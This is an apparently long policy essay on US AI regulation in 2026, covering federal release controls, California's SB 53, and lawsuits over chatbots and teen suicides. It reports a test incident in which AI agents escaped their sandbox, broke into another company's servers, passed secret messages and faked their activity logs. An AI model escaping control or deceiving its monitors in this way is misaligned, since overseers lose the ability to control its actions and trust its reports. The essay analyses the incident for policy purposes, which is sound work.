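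The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile". The episode showed companies planning a launch that the government might intervene, but not what would satisfy it. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two opponents of heavy AI regulation, make a similar complaint in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They expect unexplained orders to make developers "slow-walk new models" and deprive the public of useful tools. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to state its policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

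One argument for fast executive action is that no better option exists. Congress has given no agency the power to hold back a dangerous model, and writing an ordinary regulation can take a year or more. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release. Attackers could have done a great deal of damage while officials collected public comments if the government was right about the danger, whereas a mistaken order meant that customers lost two products for less than three weeks. An official who has to decide overnight with incomplete evidence could reasonably prefer to risk an unnecessary order.

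Mayer Brown says Commerce used the tools it had and could still replace its private letters with a published control based on technical thresholds. Just Security criticizes the secrecy but acknowledges that Commerce may have no alternative to one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

This argument justifies acting quickly, but it is a much weaker case for withholding the reasons or leaving the criteria unwritten. California also acted quickly when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but it gave public reasons and used a permit system that also applied to Cruise's competitors. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

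Such a process would need a way to rate how serious a bypass is, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Developers who write this scale have a conflict of interest, since a low score keeps their products on sale. Still, a shared scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic a specific question to debate in June.

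### Has a federal test changed a release?

No public record shows that the center's testing has blocked or delayed the release of a frontier model, but it has led developers to fix flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product already on the market that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

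The withdrawal of Fable is weaker evidence that federal testing works than it appears. The government had helped test the safeguards before launch, and the release went ahead. Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the order. After the order, the center's own tests may have helped Anthropic get its models back.

OpenAI's staged launch comes closest to showing that federal testing prevents harm, because the company showed its models to the government and then narrowed their release at the government's request. But neither side has published what officials tested, whether the center was involved, or what they found. Officials may have made the request because of a worrying result, or because they were generally nervous two weeks after the order to Anthropic.

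The center may also have prompted changes that nobody has disclosed. A developer that receives a private warning a month before launch has good reason to fix the problem quietly, and the public has no right under the developer's agreement with the center to hear about it. The dispute over Fable would be easier to settle than most, because the center has already tested both sets of safeguards. It could publish those results with the sensitive details removed, as it did with its tests of Kimi K3.

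## California's frontier AI law and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the federal government, California has binding rules for frontier models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report certain dangerous events, but it gives no state body the power to test a model or hold back its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. The state's emergency office concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

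### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer is *large*, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

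| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new model | All frontier developers. Large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers |
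| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers | Large developers |

The safety framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it guards the model's weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. SB 53 doesn't specify the danger level or the protections, so a cautious company takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one. A company can face a penalty for breaking its framework, but it can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

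Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who finds a danger outside her own job must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

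SB 53's limits were deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles for lawmakers without endorsing a bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" to carrying out the group's recommendations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the case for this approach, which is that the state can start with transparency and collect evidence for later rules without halting development of a valuable technology. The incident reports are especially important because they are supposed to supply much of that evidence.

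### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four things:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
3. a frontier model gets out of control, "causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"

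A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

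A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027.

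These definitions leave out a wide range of incidents between a harmless glitch and a disaster. Under SB 53, a model that escapes its developer's control and damages other companies' computers may not be reportable unless it hurts someone, causes damage on an enormous scale or fits the fourth category. NHTSA's crash order for cars, by contrast, covers an air bag deployment even if nobody is hurt and the software did nothing wrong.

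### The break-in and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and, looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

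Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company discovered the activity through an alert from its own monitoring on July 19. It had connected the activity to Hugging Face by the next day and made its role public on July 21.

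On August 10, a state Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the Mission Local news article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

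Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for the first three categories, because nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out, and the office didn't address it in either statement as reported by Mission Local. Independent investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

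SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, such as one that gives a model an incentive to disable its monitor to see whether it will. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking and the models' deception of their developer was unexpected.

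The remaining condition is that the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It arguably did, because the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control among the ways a catastrophe could begin, and the models did both. But stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. The office's reading is reasonable, though OpenAI could also reasonably have filed a report.

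A report on the break-in would have added little, because SB 53 would have given OpenAI until early August to file it and the company disclosed the break-in publicly on July 21. Reports of the earlier warning signs could have been more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A duty to report serious control failures within 15 days, even harmless ones, could have alerted the state to the May activity in June, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

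A duty to report early warning signs might still not have prevented the attack. The emergency office can't order a company to stop a test. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the earlier signs or understand their significance, and a company can't report signs it hasn't recognized. The best argument for such a duty is that someone would have had to write the signs down and explain them to a person outside the team. Tesla's quick work on an update after it reported a fatal crash suggests that reporting sometimes helps.

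Companies can't be relied on to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since publicized further incidents of agents acting without authorization. But Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

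### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorneys general in other states began asking questions before California's did. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. Neither Iowa nor Alabama has a frontier AI law.

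California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been preparing for such cases. In February he told Reuters, in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), that he was building an AI accountability program, and his office was already investigating sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. He opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and announced a subpoena on October 1. (The Federal Trade Commission was by then investigating OpenAI too.)

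On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The office also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit.

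The complaint and OpenAI's August account differ on how the company learned that it had lost control of its agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has claimed that it found out only when Hugging Face informed it. In the August account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring detected the problem and that it notified Hugging Face. The difference matters because the state's case depends partly on how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

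The complaint's title page cites two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. A public nuisance is conduct that harms the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as polluting the air. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the known victims were a few companies and their users. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) offers one answer, that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The deception claim is more conventional, but the state must show that OpenAI's specific assurances were misleading when it made them.

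SB 53 might still matter in court because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company can break those rules without a reportable incident. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

OpenAI has made most of the changes so far voluntarily. It says it locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, built more isolated test environments and tightened limits on internet access. These measures sound sensible, but SB 53 does not require any outside body to check that they work.

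### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On August 22, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By August it was also calling the break-in a "warning shot" and predicting that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

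OpenAI may have changed its mind after seeing what its models could do. It also had practical reasons to support a new law. Fifteen states had written to it, and supporting a law was an easy way to show that it took the matter seriously. A reporting duty would also apply to its competitors, which otherwise could keep similar incidents quiet while OpenAI was criticized for disclosing its own. These motives don't make the proposal bad. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose most look the most dangerous, and requiring every company to report would correct that.

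### Would the vetoed bill have covered the break-in?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

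The bill's text largely supports him. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet. Qualifying incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls. The break-in fits both descriptions. OpenAI could still have argued that it didn't demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million, but its argument for not reporting would have been much weaker than it was under SB 53.

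SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and further measures against this sort of loss of control. An audit might well have found weaknesses in the test environment, although a yearly audit can miss a problem that develops in weeks. The shutdown requirement would probably have helped less, because OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, when its staff looked at the alert and decided to let it continue.

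In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so "could give the public a false sense of security". He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings. He later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The break-in doesn't support his objection about model size, because the model mainly responsible was almost certainly large enough for SB 1047 to cover. OpenAI says it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's leading models.

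The objection may become stronger, though. If small or open models soon match OpenAI's at hacking, a rule based on training computation will miss many of them. SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it. Khanna prefers federal regulation. Newsom's spokesperson answered that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated". That is true, but the break-in that exposed the need for an update had already happened.

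### New York, Illinois and outside verifiers

New York is one of two states that have followed California. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, while California gave that work to an emergency office.

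The shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the event. For a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, how broadly New York's regulators read their definition of an incident would matter more than whether they got the report in three days or fifteen.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring independent auditors, the main safeguard that California dropped along with SB 1047. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators but can decide what they examine. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack on the condition that they not assess how well the company had responded. A legal duty to hire an auditor could remove some of that control, but not necessarily if developers can choose and pay their auditors, as employers do under New York City's hiring law.

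California has also considered letting private verifiers certify AI developers. Under a 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would have approved the verifiers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given companies a reason to submit to serious checks without requiring a large state agency to carry them out. But if several verifiers competed for the same few customers, the most lenient might get the business, and injured people could lose a claim because of a certificate that was too easy to get. The plan would have depended on how willing the attorney general was to remove weak verifiers.

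### Two assessments of the transparency laws

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence and checks the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

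The writers know the subject well but are not entirely independent. Since contributing, one writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency office, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a think tank that generally favors free markets, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), its report, also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. AEI stresses that these laws hold developers to safety commitments, while Carnegie focuses more on how a state could verify them.

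The Hugging Face case partly supports AEI's argument, because the part of SB 53 that failed was its most prescriptive, a fixed list of incidents that lawmakers wrote before anything like the attack had happened. But loosening the rules for companies wouldn't have solved the problem, because OpenAI already had a lot of flexibility. A better rule might require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems, with a brief report for minor cases and a full one for serious cases. The emergency office's worry about a flood of trivial reports is fair, but graded deadlines like those in NHTSA's crash order would ease it.

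### The federal effort to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants federal policy to replace many state AI laws, an approach called *preemption*. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws that it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

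An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. That is difficult when Congress has passed so little legislation on AI. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suggested that it might use its authority to preempt state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

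The campaign hasn't stopped states from regulating frontier models. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and New York and Illinois had enacted laws of their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across states and other countries, on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Colorado has retreated the most, replacing its broader law against algorithmic discrimination after xAI sued. It is hard to know how many other bills failed because legislators feared a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

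The argument for preemption is serious. An AI model is the same product in every state, and a developer that has to satisfy 50 definitions of an incident may spend its safety staff's time on paperwork. California accepts this reasoning for its own cities and counties, since SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The law also lets the state's emergency office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, which a developer could then follow instead.

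No such federal rule exists, so preemption now would remove the state duties without a binding replacement. A preemption law with a strong federal reporting duty could be better than California's current law, especially if it covered events like the one at Hugging Face. But it might not end California's lawsuit, because the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to every kind of business, and a federal law aimed at AI statutes could leave them in force.

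## Chatbots and young users: lawsuits after deaths

No US agency has to approve a chatbot before teenagers can use it as a friend or confidant. After several young users died by suicide, their families sued the companies behind the chatbots, and state attorneys general later sued too. The lawsuits probably led companies to add parental controls and age limits sooner, but these changes came months or years after the deaths. The leading case was settled on undisclosed terms before a jury could decide whether the chatbot was defective.

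### The death of Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, many of which other users created. According to the allegations summarized in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot called LaMDA at Google. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left that November and formed Character Technologies. If this account is accurate, the only known barrier to releasing this kind of chatbot was Google's own review, which no longer applied to the engineers once they left.

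In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app, which was then rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones* and became deeply attached to one of them. His parents saw him withdraw from friends and sports and took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died on February 28, 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

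His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google on October 22, 2024 (date from Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into sexualized conversations and encouraged him to take his life. The company said it cared deeply about its users' safety, according to the Free Speech Center, but argued in court that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product. Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI.

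### Defects, warnings and negligence

Garcia relied on legal theories that courts had developed mostly for physical goods and ordinary carelessness. A product has a *design defect* if its design is unreasonably dangerous, even when every copy works as the maker intended. As evidence of a defect, Garcia pointed to characters that imitate human mannerisms and insist they are real people. She also claimed *failure to warn*, saying she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Finally, she claimed *negligence*, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.

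She also argued for *strict liability*, under which a maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. This matters for AI because a developer can often show that it tested its model and followed industry practice, but still can't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so Conway didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

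*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique by the law professor Goldman, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app does. He has a point about a character that claims to be human, since that claim is both a design choice and a statement. A missing age check is easier to separate from what a character says. Goldman answers that the Constitution forbids the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. That argument became somewhat weaker about five weeks after the ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Age checks are harder to justify for chatbots, since most of what they produce is lawful for children to read.

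Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. One theory was that Google had supplied a component of the product, because it had allegedly built the underlying model and then provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Another was that Google had knowingly helped put a dangerous product on the market, because its own researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

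Goldman worries that this reasoning could make a model's developer liable for every app that another company builds on it, and that developers would respond by refusing outside customers. Conway's ruling is narrower. She wrote that Garcia's claim would have failed if it had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. But many consumer apps run on another company's model, often with close technical support, and the ruling leaves model developers unsure how much help they can give without becoming liable.

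### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies based its main defense on the First Amendment, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for them. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales ban on behalf of the young men it affected.

However, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the Constitution protects, but she thought they hadn't explained how it resembled them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech.

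The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech, since people read it for ideas and stories, much as they read a book. But courts already hold speakers liable for some harmful speech, including fraud and defamation, so classing the output as speech wouldn't have ended Garcia's case. She would have had to show why this speech fell outside the usual protection, or rely more on features such as the lack of age checks.

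The other defense technology companies usually raise is Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. Section 230 is not among the defendants' main arguments in Conway's order.

The defense fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own system writes the answer. In 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that the law might not protect AI-generated text for this reason. A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompts shaped the result. Character.AI might have a stronger argument than most developers because users write its custom characters, but Garcia alleged that those characters depend mainly on the company's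 programming and training data.

Even where Section 230 covers some of a product's content, it doesn't always protect the product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court reasoned that they were suing over Snap's design, not over anything a user had posted. Families suing chatbot developers can make the same argument.

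### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, in what was widely reported as the first wrongful death case against the company. They allege in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over several months it discussed suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody intervened.

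In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The warnings show that a safeguard existed and kept responding, but also that the conversations continued after each one. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The FDA's outside advisers raised a similar concern about long-term use a few months later.

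Other families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's courts. Many of these now form a single coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

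### How long the safeguards took

| Event | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | Fall 2022 | November 30, 2022 |
| Death that led to the first wrongful death suit | February 28, 2024 | April 11, 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 22, 2024 | August 26, 2025 |
| First tools for parents | March 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Broader limits for minors | Ban on open-ended chat, by November 25, 2025 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |

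Garcia sued 237 days after her son Sewell's death, and the Raines sued 137 days after their son Adam's. Character.AI began giving parents a summary of their child's activity about five months after Garcia sued. It stopped minors from chatting freely about eight months later, 21 months after Sewell's death. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, when ChatGPT had been available for almost three years. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a fuller set of protections in August 2026, 16 months after Adam's death.

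The true delays may be longer, because the first death to reach a court isn't always the first to occur. In September 2025 a Colorado family sued Character Technologies over the death of their 13-year-old daughter in November 2023, three months before Sewell died. If anyone had known then to look at the app, and if the company had been required to report what it found, Sewell's parents might have heard of the danger in time.

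OpenAI's quick response in September 2025 is good evidence that a lawsuit can lead a company to change its product, although the lawsuit wasn't the only pressure. That month the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect minors. Parents also spoke to a Senate committee, and one of them, Garcia (2025), criticized how chatbots' memory captures a "psychiatric profile" of children. Character.AI announced its ban in late October, two weeks after California had passed a law on companion chatbots. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these pressures contributed to the changes.

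### Tests of the safeguards

Independent tests from 2025 give some reason to doubt Character.AI's protections for minors at the time. Adults working with two child safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, posed as children on the platform. In 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, the groups logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Harmful conversations were therefore easy to find on accounts registered to minors, months after the company introduced its first teen protections. The figure isn't an estimate of what a typical child would see, because the groups chose which characters to test and what counted as harm.

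In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared two OpenAI models on the same 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5, the newer model, gave harmful answers to 63 prompts (53%), and GPT-4o to 52 (43%). The testers used the underlying models rather than ChatGPT, which has further safeguards. The comparison suggests that a newer model isn't always safer, but it is a poor measure of how ChatGPT responds to a teenager whose parents have turned on parental controls.

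The controls are also easy to bypass. A Washington Post columnist reported in October 2025 that he got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Parental controls help when parents know about the chatbot and the child cooperates. Sewell's parents took away his phone five days before he died, but he found it.

These tests predate Character.AI's ban and ChatGPT for Teens, so they can't show whether either works. A convincing test would run the same long conversations on teen and adult accounts over several weeks and measure how often the company mistakes a child for an adult. OpenAI could run this test now and publish the results, but no general federal rule requires it to.

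### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated, share lawyers and use long identical passages in their complaints, as Bernard and Hendrix note, but each filed in its own state's courts. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states may now hear many of the same claims.

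The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it knew of serious dangers, including that the chatbot could encourage suicide and violence, give bad medical advice and reinforce delusions. They also cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, 12 and up or 13 and up, and say it broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Separately, they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, drawing on the Hugging Face break-in.

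This approach avoids the hardest part of a death case, which is showing that the chatbot, and not something else, caused the death. Garcia and the Raines had to argue this, but a state can win a deception case by showing that a company's assurances were misleading. The weakness is that a company could satisfy a pure deception claim by promising less, without changing the product. However, the states are also demanding strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026).

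OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the company also said it would keep improving its protections for children. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is reasonable, because a court order against it would bind no other developer. But attorneys general can sue only under existing laws, and OpenAI's competitors would notice a large judgment.

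The eight states suing OpenAI have a recent precedent in Meta's settlement with states over children's safety, which Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts at $18 billion. But forty-two attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, so the action against OpenAI is starting out much smaller. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which may make it harder for the Trump administration to dismiss such cases as Democratic states' hostility to the industry. No court had ruled on the states' claims when they filed, and the Meta cases took about three years to settle.

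### Rules for companion chatbots

California tried to prevent further injuries with SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

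Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suing is easier than it was for Garcia, because lacking a crisis procedure breaches a specific duty and the plaintiff doesn't have to persuade a judge that the software is a product. The plaintiff would still have to show that the breach caused the injury.

A weak point in the law is that its extra duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so a company that doesn't check ages will owe them to fewer users. The three-hour reminder also seems unlikely to do much for a teenager in crisis, though it costs operators almost nothing. The annual reports on crisis referrals may be the most useful part. Operators must send them to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027, more than three years after Sewell's death. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a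 stricter bill, saying it could amount to a total ban on minors using such products.

The FTC's 2025 orders could supply evidence sooner. The agency issued them under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked the seven companies how they make money from engagement, measure harm and enforce age limits. The companies have to answer, but the FTC can't use such a study to force them to change a product. Its later investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is separate and could lead to enforcement.

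### Settlement, bankruptcy and deterrence

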